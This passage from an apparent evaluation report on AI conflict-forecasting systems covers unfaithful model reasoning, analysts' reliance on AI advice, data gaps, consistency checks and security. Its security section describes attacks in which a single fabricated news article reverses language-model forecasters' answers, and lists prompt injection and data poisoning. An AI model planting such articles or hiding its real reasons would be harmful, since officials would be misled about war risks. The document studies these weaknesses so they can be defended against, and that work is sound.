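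In a third experiment, the team gave a larger version of the model an empty space in place of its reasoning, so that it had to answer immediately. On the main test set, this answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67 per cent of questions. The model's stated confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning, and writing out the reasons raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

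These models are small by the standards of late 2026. The study's questions include which court will hear a rapper's case and which stadium will host a football match, and it gives no separate results for armed conflict. An agent that searches for half an hour cannot base an answer on articles it has not yet found, but it could choose an answer after the first few and spend the remaining time collecting support for it.

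Sarfati and colleagues suggest examining the model's internal activity instead of its written reasons. They trained a "probe", a small classifier that uses this activity to estimate whether a forecast will prove right. When they removed or planted an article, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the model's stated probability in 84 per cent of cases. The probe was also better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. When that confidence was 93 per cent, the model was right only 70 per cent of the time. An agency can use a probe only if it has access to the model's internal activity, which commercial chatbot services do not usually provide.

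### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad

Whether unfaithful reasons do harm depends partly on how readers respond to them. One mistake is automation bias, which means relying on an automated system more than its record justifies. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, which means choosing one's own judgement over the system's advice when the evidence favours the system.

The best-known national-security experiment on these mistakes is dated, since its survey took place in 2022. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seven or ten seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or switch. The advice was right or wrong at random. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching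 was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, their main measure included switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so less switching did not necessarily mean better judgement.

A better goal is justified reliance, which means accepting good advice and rejecting bad. To measure it, an experimenter has to know which advice was good. Suppose three analysts each receive the same 20 recommendations, of which 14 are sound and 6 are faulty:

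| Analyst | Reported trust | Sound advice accepted | Faulty advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 out of 10 | 13 of 14 | 1 of 6 | 18 of 20 |
| B | 7 out of 10 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 6 | 10 of 20 |
| C | 9 out of 10 | 14 of 14 | 6 of 6 | 14 of 20 |

A and B report the same trust and accept 14 recommendations each, so they would look the same on a trust questionnaire or in a count of acceptances. But A makes almost twice as many correct decisions as B. C accepts every recommendation and still does better than B, because most of them are sound.

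Something similar happened with real people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The two groups reported almost the same trust in AI, at 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public on a 0 to 1 scale. But the cadets switched to a wrong answer given by the AI in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, against 9.0 per cent for the public. Among only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

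Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish that. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, by which time AI was more familiar, and they volunteered in return for a small course bonus. Horowitz told Defense One in 2026 that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they take as a sign of algorithm aversion. This figure is hard to interpret. Its denominator is roughly the number of rounds in which people received any AI advice, so it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

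Applying the idea to conflict forecasts takes more work. An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, so a system's label for it is right or wrong, but a 20 per cent warning of conflict is not faulty just because no conflict follows. Experimenters could plant known errors in some forecasts, such as a false report of a coup attempt, and count how many analysts notice them. They could also ask analysts for their own probabilities on many questions, with and without the system's help, and compare the Brier scores.

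### Do explanations improve judgement?

In the aircraft experiments, people received advice without reasons. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments that added explanations, in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap. The study found no evidence of automation bias.

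According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's advice. But willingness to approve a strike measures whether officers accept advice, not how carefully they evaluate it. The gap between human and AI advice would close even if explanations led officers to approve sound and unsound strikes alike. To rule this out, the researchers would need to include recommendations they knew to be wrong and report how often explanations helped people reject them.

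An older study did look at accuracy. The National Intelligence University (2023), which trains American intelligence staff, reported that experienced professionals were more accurate at cognitive tasks when an AI system's recommendations were more explainable. The self-described experts nevertheless engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Their performance and their enthusiasm evidently did not rise together, which is another reason not to judge an explanation by how much people like the system. Nor do explanations reliably produce trust in the first place. An experiment at the fashion company Tapestry found that people do not always trust a model more when they can see how it works, according to MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?*

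People can also rely on a system too little and too much at once. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. The same people made less effort when the AI was confident. The researchers calculated that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and let people decide the rest after seeing its prediction.

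That policy suits fact-checking, where a company can test the AI's confidence against thousands of settled claims. It would be risky for the start of wars. There are few past outbreaks to show whether the confidence is deserved, and the forecaster that Sarfati and colleagues tested was consistently overconfident when it gave its answer a better than even chance of being right. A ministry that wants its analysts to keep making an effort might ask them to write down their own estimate before they see the system's. (The aircraft experiments used this order, although they did not test whether it helped.)

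### Analysts with a language model at hand

The experiment closest to assisted forecasting is small and already dated. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence*, gave 29 German soldiers 30 minutes to analyse 50 news reports about the 2017 poison-gas attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria. Fourteen had automatic summaries and labels for names and places, plus a language-model search tool that answered questions and cited the passages it used. The other fifteen had an ordinary keyword search.

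The soldiers with AI averaged 18.2 points on factual questions, and the others averaged 11.5. Both groups then rated the likelihood of statements, some of which were forecasts, such as whether Syria would admit responsibility under international pressure. The AI group's ratings were closer to those of seven experienced analysts who had worked without a time limit. They deviated from the analysts' ratings by an average of 0.85, compared with 1.04 for the other group, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The AI group was not significantly more confident in its judgements.

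The study measured agreement with experts, who can be wrong about the future, so it does not show that the tool improved anyone's forecasts. The soldiers may have benefited mostly from getting through more of the reports. The tool also failed on two trick questions. One asked which other nations had taken part in an American air strike, when none had. The tool gave a wrong answer because it always found some passage that seemed to fit. An analyst who asked it why a war was about to start would presumably have received an answer even if the reports contained none.

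Senior officials in Britain have been wary of AI. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly from government. It also included an exercise in which 16 senior officials dealt with an imaginary threat to an election, using invented output from an AI system. The officials examined the AI's findings much more critically than they would other intelligence, and they wanted corroboration before taking any high-stakes action. Only a minority asked for further technical detail, such as how the developers had trained the models.

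The study was qualitative, so it has no effect sizes, and the officials knew that researchers were watching. Their attitudes may also have changed since the exercise in January 2024. The officials had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to determine causes. This finding is still relevant to written reasons because a language model's explanation of why war is likely consists largely of claims about causes.

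University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) describes a study that rated Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot against ODNI's tradecraft standards for analysts. The chatbots scored highest for clear argument, relevance and the analysis of alternatives. They had difficulty describing the quality of their sources, expressing uncertainty, and separating facts from assumptions and judgements. A reader needs those things to decide whether to accept a forecast, and a well-organised argument can distract from their absence. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. The warning is reasonable, though the experiments with soldiers and fact-checkers found both reluctance to use AI and excessive reliance on it.

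### A contest for forecasts and explanations

Canada's Department of National Defence is unusual in offering prizes for explanations as well as accuracy in its contest to forecast deaths in armed conflict. According to the department's *Fast forward*, up to ten finalists each receive 25,000 Canadian dollars to develop their entries, and the three best combinations of forecast and explanation win 150,000, 75,000 and 50,000 dollars. Concordia University in Montreal received one of the finalists' grants for *Explainable AI and Machine Learning-based Methodologies for Forecasting Emerging Global Threats*, which runs until May 2027.

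The ministry eventually wants to build the models into its analysts' tools "while addressing the challenges of trust and accountability". It defines an explanation as an account of how a model reasons, functions or behaves, in terms people can understand. A chart of SHAP values or a page of prose could qualify. The contest description does not specify how the judges will weigh explanations against forecasts, or whether they will test either kind of explanation for faithfulness.

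A judge who reads ten explanations and picks the most convincing will tend to reward good writing. A contestant could use a language model to write a plausible story around each number from a statistical forecaster. To reward explanations that help analysts judge which forecasts to trust, the ministry could give analysts the finalists' forecasts with faults planted in some of them, and award part of the prize for the faults that the explanations helped them find.

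### Something to check

Supporters of written reasons can accept most of this evidence and still prefer a forecast that comes with reasons. An official given a probability of 20 per cent and nothing else can only accept or reject it. If the forecast comes with the reason that soldiers have abandoned two border posts, the official can call the embassy to check. The official can do this whatever role the claim played in the calculation, and if the claim is false, will have learned something about the quality of the model's information. In a 2025 post that *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* cites, Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng of the AI evaluator METR similarly argue that a chain of thought may be highly informative even when it is unfaithful.

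The planted-article test supports this reply. In about four-fifths of the questions, the model was misled but named the false article, so an analyst who checked its sources would have had a good chance of catching the problem. But the deletion test shows that such checking is limited, because an analyst can check only the reasons the model gives. If those all turn out to be true, the analyst may become more confident in the forecast even though an article the model never mentioned had raised it.

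An agency can look for those omissions by running the deletion test itself. Software could rerun each important forecast with one source removed at a time, repeating each run several times to allow for chance, and list the sources whose removal changes the forecast most. The analyst would then know which reports to check first, whether or not the model's written reasons mentioned them. This would also reduce some of the manual checking, which Hughes and colleagues warn could use up the time the AI was meant to save. The list would still miss a claim that appears in several articles, because removing one would leave the others. The software would have to remove all of those articles together.

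## Robustness: missing data, revised data and a changing world

Deleting an article on purpose shows whether a forecast depends on it. Reports also disappear by accident, because a government cuts the mobile network or a radio station loses its funding, and death tolls change months after the first count. A robust system keeps performing when this happens. (Deliberate falsification is a matter of security, because an adversary would choose whichever error does the most damage.)

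The word "robust" means little until someone names the disturbance and the loss of performance they will tolerate. A supplier might promise, for example, that losing a fifth of the recent reports from Nigeria would worsen the system's Brier score by no more than 0.0005. In general terms, the promise is:

L(disturbed inputs) − L(normal inputs) ≤ ε

L is a score on which lower is better, calculated against the same outcomes both times, and ε is the tolerated loss.

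The tolerance has to be small. In the earlier example of 10,000 country-months, the warning system scored only 0.001 better than someone who gave every country a 1 per cent risk, so with a tolerance of 0.001 it could lose that whole advantage and still pass. The person who always says 1 per cent would pass any such test, because their forecasts use no data. A buyer therefore needs to see the score itself as well as the change in it.

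A system can also withstand one disturbance and fail under another. The European Commission's risk index relies on national conditions that change slowly, so a week without news hardly affects it, but for the same reason it would be slow to respond to a coup.

### Silence that looks like peace

UCDP and ACLED record only violence that somebody reports. When fighting breaks out where no journalist can work, the data show zero deaths, as they would for a peaceful month. *The underreported death toll of wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of Afghanistan in which international news covered only 28.5 per cent of the deadly attacks that insurgents started in 2008.

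In the Africa desk's country, a false zero for last month could pull the forecast down just as the danger rose. False zeros in the training data lead a model to predict too little violence in remote districts. They also distort the system's score, because evaluators would count a correct warning as a false alarm if nobody recorded the violence.

Many sources went silent in 2025, after the United States froze foreign aid and local media, aid groups and monitors closed or cut back. ACLED's *The Raleigh Report* (2025) cited early estimates of a drop of at least 5 per cent in reported conflict events worldwide. In extreme cases, it added, a country could lose half of its usual conflict information. ACLED keeps a public list of gaps and additions, which shows how unevenly they fall:

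| Country | What changed | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Benin | Lost a partner's data in June 2025; gap still open | Partner contributed to about 65% of events |
| DR Congo | An important eastern source went offline in November 2023 | Source contributed to about 25% of events |
| Nigeria | Lost a partner in March 2025; ACLED published replacement data for March to September in March 2026 | Partner contributed to about 20% of events |
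| Somalia | Gained a local network in June 2025 | About 50% more events a week |
| Ukraine | Gained military sources in June 2025, covering the war since February 2022 | 13,802 more events and at least 24,000 more deaths |

A model could treat the loss in Benin as a sharp fall in violence and the new network in Somalia as an escalation, even if the level of violence had not changed in either country.

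The data for other features has also declined. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Changes to data availability on HDX in 2025* (2026) reports that up-to-date data became scarcer in 11 of 20 categories, with a 45 per cent drop for basic population figures. The UN's refugee and migration agencies started 2026 with about 40 per cent fewer data staff. According to the Center for Global Development, the World Food Programme held 800,000 interviews in 2025, down from 1.1 million the year before. The famine-warning network FEWS NET closed in January 2025 (Feinstein International Center, *What the FEWS NET closure means for famine prevention*) but was publishing global analysis again by June.

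To test for such losses, an evaluator deletes one source's reports, runs the system again and compares the scores. Deleting events at random would be too easy a test, because it would leave some reports from every battle zone, while real losses are concentrated in particular areas. ACLED's missing partner in Benin mainly covered three northern departments, so a realistic test would delete most of the reports from those three.

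Removing the source only from the latest inputs shows how the system would perform in the week the source closed. Retraining the model without the source shows how well the system could perform once its builders had adapted. Mittermaier and Gottwick retrained their West African models without whole groups of features. Judging by their results, a system like theirs would probably lose little accuracy without its soil-moisture readings or its surveys of trust in local government. It depends much more on the conflict records, which the closures of 2025 damaged.

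Any such comparison also has to allow for chance, which often affected the scores in that study more than the choice of features did. If deleting a source raises the error by 3 per cent, but changing the random seed can do the same, the evaluator cannot tell whether the source mattered. Training both versions with, say, twenty different seeds and comparing the averages would give a clearer answer.

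### Death tolls that change

Reported deaths are also uncertain. Under UCDP's rules, staff record "many" deaths in a news report as 3 and "dozens" as 24. Vesco and colleagues, whose team includes the leader of VIEWS, asked the staff how far to trust such figures. For recorded tolls from 0 to 100,000, thirteen staff members gave probabilities that the true toll lay in various ranges, and the team fitted a statistical distribution to their answers.

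The staff believed that UCDP usually records too few deaths. The average plausible toll was about twice the recorded figure for an event with one recorded death, and about 30 per cent higher for an event with 100. Syria's conflict in 2020–2022 consisted mostly of small events, so its estimated total was almost 60 per cent above the recorded one. Ethiopia's average estimate for the same years was close to the recorded total but much less certain, because a single entry accounted for 75,340 deaths. The model gave roughly a 10 per cent chance that Ethiopia's recorded total was at least 10,000 too low, and a similar chance that it was at least 10,000 too high.

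These figures are expert beliefs and leave out events that nobody reported, but they are a much better source of test noise than an arbitrary "plus or minus 10 per cent". The team published software that draws plausible death tolls for any UCDP event, so an evaluator could redraw the whole dataset a hundred times and see how much the forecasts change. If a country had twenty events last month with one recorded death each, the recorded total of 20 would be below VIEWS's country threshold of 25, but the average plausible total would be about 40. A forecast that changes greatly between the redrawn versions depends on a distinction the data cannot support. Vesco and colleagues expect their estimates to improve forecasting, but their study does not test this.

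Later corrections to the data cause a different problem. UCDP warns that its final yearly dataset will omit some of its provisional monthly events and add new ones. A researcher who tests a model on 2022 today can therefore give it corrected 2021 data that forecasters did not have at the time.

A fair test uses only what was known on the forecast date. The evaluator trains the model on the data release available that day, scores its forecasts against the latest record, and then repeats the exercise with revised data. The difference between the two scores is the cost of working from provisional figures. (This is possible only if someone has kept the old releases.)

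The 2023/24 VIEWS challenge met part of this standard, because forecasts for each test year could use data only up to the previous October. However, Hegre and colleagues had final UCDP data for the test years 2018 to 2023 and only provisional records for early 2024. If the teams trained on the final versions, their scores for the earlier years may be slightly better than they could have achieved at the time.

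Forecasters can also estimate the final count from the latest one, a method statisticians call nowcasting. If a country's first count has usually reached 80 per cent of the final one, a first count of 40 events suggests a final count of about 50. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) warns that forecasters who treat the latest count as complete will probably understate the uncertainty of their forecasts. Nowcasting works only if researchers understand what causes the delays. If a source closes permanently, for example, the usual 80 per cent no longer applies.

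### Nigeria in two datasets

UCDP and ACLED would differ even with perfect reporting, because they count different things. UCDP concentrates on organised groups and includes them only once violence reaches a minimum level. According to its guide to the data, UCDP aims for consistent comparison between countries and years rather than the fullest picture of any one conflict. ACLED also includes smaller incidents and less organised groups.

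Mittermaier and Gottwick preferred ACLED partly because of maps of Nigeria in 2020. Even with the protests, riots and "strategic developments" that UCDP does not cover excluded, ACLED recorded more events than UCDP in the centre and north-east, and these extra events matched the places where qualitative accounts put the worst communal fighting. A model trained on UCDP's data would therefore learn far too low a level of violence for parts of central Nigeria.

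An evaluator can test how much the choice of dataset matters by training the same model on each one and comparing which places it ranks as most dangerous. The probabilities are not directly comparable, because a 20 per cent chance of violence means something different under each definition. If central Nigeria ranks high in one version and low in the other, the official has to decide which definition suits the decision. For example, a ministry with aid workers in farming villages would care about clashes that UCDP leaves out.

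### When the world changes

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The distribution of the inputs, P(x), may change while the probability of an outcome given those inputs, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, more countries may hold disputed elections, with each one as dangerous as before. P(y | x) may also change while the inputs look familiar, as when ceasefires that used to last for years begin to collapse within weeks. This second kind of shift is harder to detect because nothing in the inputs looks unusual.

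Wars between states could cause both kinds of change. Models have learned mostly from civil wars, where last month's deaths are the best guide to next month's, but an invading army can gather at a border for weeks before anyone dies. Some models also cannot forecast unprecedented death tolls. A random forest averages past outcomes, so it cannot predict more deaths than the highest toll in its training data, whatever the inputs. ACLED's *What’s driving conflict today?* reports that government forces took part in 74 per cent of violent events in 2025, the highest share in six years of global coverage. That figure includes governments fighting rebels, but it suggests that the mix of violence is changing.

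An evaluator can test for this by removing all wars between states, or a whole region, from the training data and then having the model forecast what was removed. Holding out random months is a much less demanding test, because a model trained on August and October of a war can easily predict September.

Rapid change within a region is already hard to forecast. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) mapped the errors of a model that forecasts from trends in past violence. The model missed violence that was spreading in Mali and along the border between Sudan and South Sudan, and it raised false alarms in north-eastern Nigeria as violence there declined. The paper argues that such false alarms may still identify dangerous places, since the long-term risk remained after Boko Haram's retreat in 2015. This is of some use to an aid agency choosing where to store food, but of less use to an embassy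 that has just evacuated its staff because of a false alarm.

A model's performance in one country is also a poor guide to its performance in another. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) tested whether GPT-4, now an old model, could predict if conflict in a given country would escalate, de-escalate, stay stable or be absent in the following month. It was right 75 per cent of the time for Sudan and 17 per cent for Somalia. Even the result for Sudan is unimpressive, because GPT-4's precision and recall there are exactly what a forecaster would get by giving the most common answer every month, a method that looks skilful only until the war changes course.

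### Checking a language model against itself

A language model's forecast can also depend on how someone words the question. Researchers look for this with consistency checks, which compare the answers to logically related questions and need no knowledge of what later happened. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, set out ten. The table applies four of them to invented answers about the Africa desk's country next month:

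| Check | Rule | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | The two probabilities add up to 100% | At least 25 deaths: 20%. Fewer than 25: 70% | Fails |
| Consequence | An event cannot be likelier than something it implies | At least 100 deaths: 24%. At least 25: 20% | Fails |
| Rewording | Same question, same answer | "At least 25 deaths": 20%. "25 deaths or more": 20% | Passes |
| Condition | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Coup: 10%. At least 25 deaths if there is a coup: 60%. Both: 6% | Passes |

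A bookmaker who used the model's probabilities for opposite outcomes could be made to lose money. A ticket paying £1 if at least 25 people die would cost 20p, and a ticket paying £1 if fewer die would cost 70p. A gambler who bought both would pay 90p and collect £1 whatever happened. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and one exists whenever a set of probabilities is incoherent.

Paleka and colleagues measure the inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee in a type of market whose prices respond to trades. For opposites, with p as the probability of the event and q as the probability of its opposite, it is:

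V = −2 ln [ √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ]

V is zero when p and q add up to 1, and a pair fails if V is 0.01 or more. The 20 and 70 per cent in the table give a V of about 0.013. Answers of 2 and 93 per cent have a total closer to 100 per cent but would give a higher V, 0.016, because the measure is stricter near 0 and 1. That suits conflict forecasting, where most probabilities are low.

More consistent models also tended to have better Brier scores, though the link was strong for some checks and weak for others. But consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate, as when someone gives every country a 1 per cent risk of conflict and a 99 per cent chance of peace.

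Recent models still contradict themselves. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models questions about future stock returns, each in a separate session. They calculated the profit a gambler could guarantee from each model's answers per £1 of tickets, valuing each ticket at what it pays if it wins. By this measure, the answers on opposites in the table would yield 5p. The average ranged from about 0.2p for the most coherent model to 20p for the least.

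Andrews and Sarkar also found that the most coherent model could become much less coherent when given an irrelevant remark, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. The worst remarks raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold, and adding a real news headline also increased it. Averaging repeated runs helped only a little, because 95 per cent of the answers were the same every time. Asking all 14 questions together almost eliminated the problem.

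In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search on questions from ForecastBench. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite should add up to 100 per cent, but the totals were off by about 22 percentage points (root mean square), which is more than the 20 per cent in the Africa desk's warning.

Removing contradictions between forecasts is easier than making the forecasts more accurate. If a system gives a 40 per cent chance of at least 25 deaths and a 50 per cent chance of at least 100, a simple repair sets both to 45 per cent, although one of the original figures may have been right. In the study, this kind of repair removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8 per cent. A language model without special training, when asked to reconcile the forecasts, also removed every contradiction but made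 the forecasts 4 per cent worse.

Yuan and colleagues did better by training a small model to compare the written reasons behind related forecasts. The model reduced contradictions by 82 to 90 per cent, depending on the type, and improved the Brier score by 9.3 per cent. Without the reasons, the Brier score improved by only 2.7 per cent, so the reasons evidently contained useful information, whether or not they were faithful.

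*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), by contrast, found that most models already handled rewording and logical relations reliably. The findings may differ partly because researchers asked the questions in different ways, since Andrews and Sarkar got much better results when they asked everything at once. Ministry officials will usually ask related questions on different days and in separate sessions, so the less favourable results are probably closer to what they would see.

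More news does not reliably improve forecasts either. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding recent articles sometimes made predictions worse, because the models gave too much weight to rumours and the latest events. In the study of GPT-4, supplying retrieved information lowered accuracy in four of the five countries and left it unchanged in the fifth.

### Monitoring a system in use

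Tests before launch cover only the disturbances that testers anticipated. Once a system is running, its operators can compare the number of reports each source sends per week with the usual number, and each feature's values with those in the training data. These checks give early warning, but many of the alarms will be unimportant. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that changes in the inputs are only weakly related to losses in performance. A whole group of features can vanish with little effect, while a short delay in another feature can do serious damage. Operators could therefore use their earlier deletion tests to set the alarms, watching most closely the sources whose removal hurt the forecasts most.

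Scores measure performance directly, but evaluators cannot score a six-month forecast until the six months have passed and the records are no longer being revised. One bad quarter may also be due to chance. Short-range forecasts give an earlier indication, though a system that does well one month ahead can do badly twelve months ahead.

Problems can also come from the forecasting system itself. PRIO's *Annual Narrative Project Report* (2026) describes the database that VIEWS built in 2020–21 as "extremely hard to maintain", especially after staff changes. The team has since rewritten the software that produces the forecasts and piloted a new database.

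### How wide should the range be?

Operators can widen the range they publish around each forecast when recent errors have grown. Conformal prediction sets the width from a system's own past errors and works with any model.

Suppose a team has 99 past forecasts that it did not use for training. It works out how many deaths each one was wrong by and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a 90 per cent range, it takes the 90th error, say 12 deaths. If the next forecast is 30 deaths, the range is 18 to 42. With n past errors and a permitted miss rate of α, the team takes the error in position k:

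k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

If the new case is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest.

The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. It also applies only to all cases taken together, not to each type of case. Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2024), in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, tested the method on one of the VIEWS sub-models. The 90 per cent ranges contained the true toll in 92 per cent of all country-months, but in only 52 per cent of those with deaths. The overall figure was high because about 87 per cent of country-months had no deaths, and the ranges contained the true toll in 98 per cent of these.

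Randahl and colleagues corrected this by sorting the past errors into bins according to how many people had died: none, 1–2, 3–7 and so on, up to 149 or more. For a new month, the program checks each possible death toll and keeps those whose distance from the forecast is within the normal limit for their bin. The resulting ranges contained the true toll about 90 per cent of the time in both quiet and violent months. They were also wider, and some had gaps, so an official might read "either 0 or 21 to 60 deaths".

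In the main test, Randahl and colleagues shuffled the months from 2000 to 2022 at random before dividing them up, which makes exchangeability much easier to satisfy than in real use. They acknowledge that this assumption is strong. They report similar results when they kept the months in order, though the ranges missed slightly too often at the extremes. A war unlike any in the record would be a harder test, because the forecast errors could be larger than any used to set the ranges. The "90 per cent" label would then be wrong when officials most needed to rely on it.

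### When to give no forecast

Sometimes the available data cannot support any useful range. Operators should decide in advance when the system will withhold a forecast, because they could use a rule written afterwards to hide embarrassing forecasts. For example, the system might withhold a forecast when the sources that usually supply more than half of a country's event reports have published nothing for two weeks, or when the inputs are far outside anything in the training data.

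Withholding an estimate is risky because violence may be beginning in a place where reports have stopped. An empty square on the map could look as reassuring as a zero. The dashboard should therefore show that reports have stopped, along with the last reliable estimate and its date, so that the Africa desk knows to call the embassy.

A system that withholds its hardest forecasts will also look more accurate if it is scored only on the rest. To prevent this, evaluators can fill each gap with a forecast from a simple baseline, such as Conflictology calculated from the last complete data, and count it in the system's score.

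## Security: deliberate manipulation of a forecasting system

The event data show no deaths this month in two provinces of the Africa desk's country. Journalists have fled the fighting in one province, so the missing reports there are a robustness problem. In the other, journalists are still working, but the government has forbidden them to report the fighting. This is a security problem because the government will respond to whatever the forecasters try next. If they turn to hospital admissions, it can close the hospitals' records too.

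A security test therefore looks for the worst disturbance that a particular adversary could cause:

max over a in A of [ L(inputs altered by a) − L(normal inputs) ] ≤ ε

The score L and the tolerated loss ε are the same as in the test for lost data. A is the set of changes the adversary can make, and the result depends heavily on which changes A includes. A system that withstands one false article may fail with sixteen, so a supplier who calls a system "secure" has to specify which adversary it is secure against.

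### Threat models

A threat model describes the adversary's aims, reach and knowledge. The aim may be to cause a false warning, which benefits a neighbouring state that wants an excuse to send troops, or to prevent a real one, which benefits a government preparing an offensive. The FAO's planned fund could add a financial motive, because a local official might bring in aid by pushing the conflict index over its threshold.

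*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current taxonomy of attacks, classifies them similarly. An adversary may want to make the system produce the wrong output (an integrity violation), stop people from using it (an availability breakdown) or extract confidential information (a privacy compromise). The taxonomy leaves out failures that involve no adversary. It also uses "robustness" for the ability to withstand attacks, so "robustness" and "security" overlap in official documents.

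| What happens | NIST's term |
|---|---|
| Invented clashes enter this month's event data and change the forecast | Evasion |
| False or slanted material enters the data from which a model learns | Data poisoning |
| A web page contains hidden instructions for any language model that reads it | Indirect prompt injection |
| An outsider copies a model by sending it many queries | Model extraction |
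| A supplier of components hides malicious code in the model | Model poisoning, a supply-chain attack |

Some routes of attack are open to far more people than others. Anyone can publish a web page and any subscriber can send queries, but few people can edit UCDP's records or a ministry's code. In a "white-box" attack the adversary knows everything about the system, and in a "black-box" attack the adversary knows little or nothing about it. VIEWS publishes its code and data, so an adversary could run a private copy and look for the invented events that would raise a forecast most. The adversary would still have to get UCDP's staff to accept those events as real.

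Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how hard that is. Staff who compare several reports would probably catch a crude fabrication, but they work from the same news as everyone else, and the monthly records are provisional. A forecaster that reads the news directly lacks even this human check.

### One false article

The best evidence on manipulating forecasting systems comes from *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026). The paper assumes an attacker who knows only the question and can only publish one invented news report, which contains no instructions to the model. Zhang and Stadie tested this attack on 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction-market questions about politics, sport and the economy, using a sealed archive of real news.

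In the first test, the false report appeared at the top of the material the model received. Of the prediction-market forecasts that had been on the other side, 74 per cent moved to the attacker's side of 50 per cent. For politics the figure was 88 per cent. Without the report, about 5 per cent changed sides by chance. A genuine article in the same position changed the side of 17 per cent of all the market forecasts, compared with 52 per cent for the false report.

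In practice the system has to find the report first. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions and let them search the archive. The table gives the results for politics:

| System | Runs that found the false report | Opposing forecasts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one search | 33% | 31% |
| AIA Forecaster (ten agents and a supervisor) | 98% | 63% |
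| Grok system (eight separate forecasts, averaged) | 97% | 74% |

The thorough systems did worse because they search more widely, which is also part of what makes them good forecasters. Their averaging diluted the false report without removing its influence. The AIA supervisor, a model that reviews the agents' forecasts, noted in 29 per cent of runs on share-price questions that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But its own forecast replaced the average only when its confidence was high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. (The vendors' real systems search the live web and may behave differently.)

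Average accuracy could hide the effects of this manipulation. On the share-price questions, the attacked forecasts were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent normally. Accuracy fell from 50 to 15 per cent when the false report pointed in the wrong direction, and rose from 46 to 86 per cent when it pointed in the right one. These effects largely cancelled out because the attacker was guessing which way the price would move. An adversary who invents a rebel army would know that the report was misleading, but a single corrupted forecast for one country would still barely change a worldwide Brier score.

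These results do not transfer directly to the Africa desk. A rise from 4 to 20 per cent would not count as a reversal, because it stays below 50, but an adversary might want exactly that kind of change. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) measured the size of the shift, using 500 settled questions from ForecastBench and an archive of 17.4 million articles. One planted article moved a small open model's forecasts by an average of 13 percentage points in the intended direction, and ten moved them by 27. Five neutral articles moved them by about 4.

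Those models were already poor forecasters. Only 15 per cent of the events happened, and someone who answered "15 per cent" every time would have had a better Brier score than any of them. A stronger model might respond less when the starting probability is low. But the problem is unlikely to disappear, given Zhang and Stadie's results for newer models and the earlier test in which Eternis-Forecaster adopted most of the false articles it received. None of these studies reports separate results for war.

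On a set of share-price questions from ForecastBench, the false report reversed 72 per cent of opposing forecasts one week ahead and 54 per cent a month ahead. An official is therefore probably more exposed to this kind of manipulation when asking about next week than when asking about next year.

### Poisoned training data

An adversary can also try to influence what a model learns. The evidence on this comes from tasks other than forecasting.

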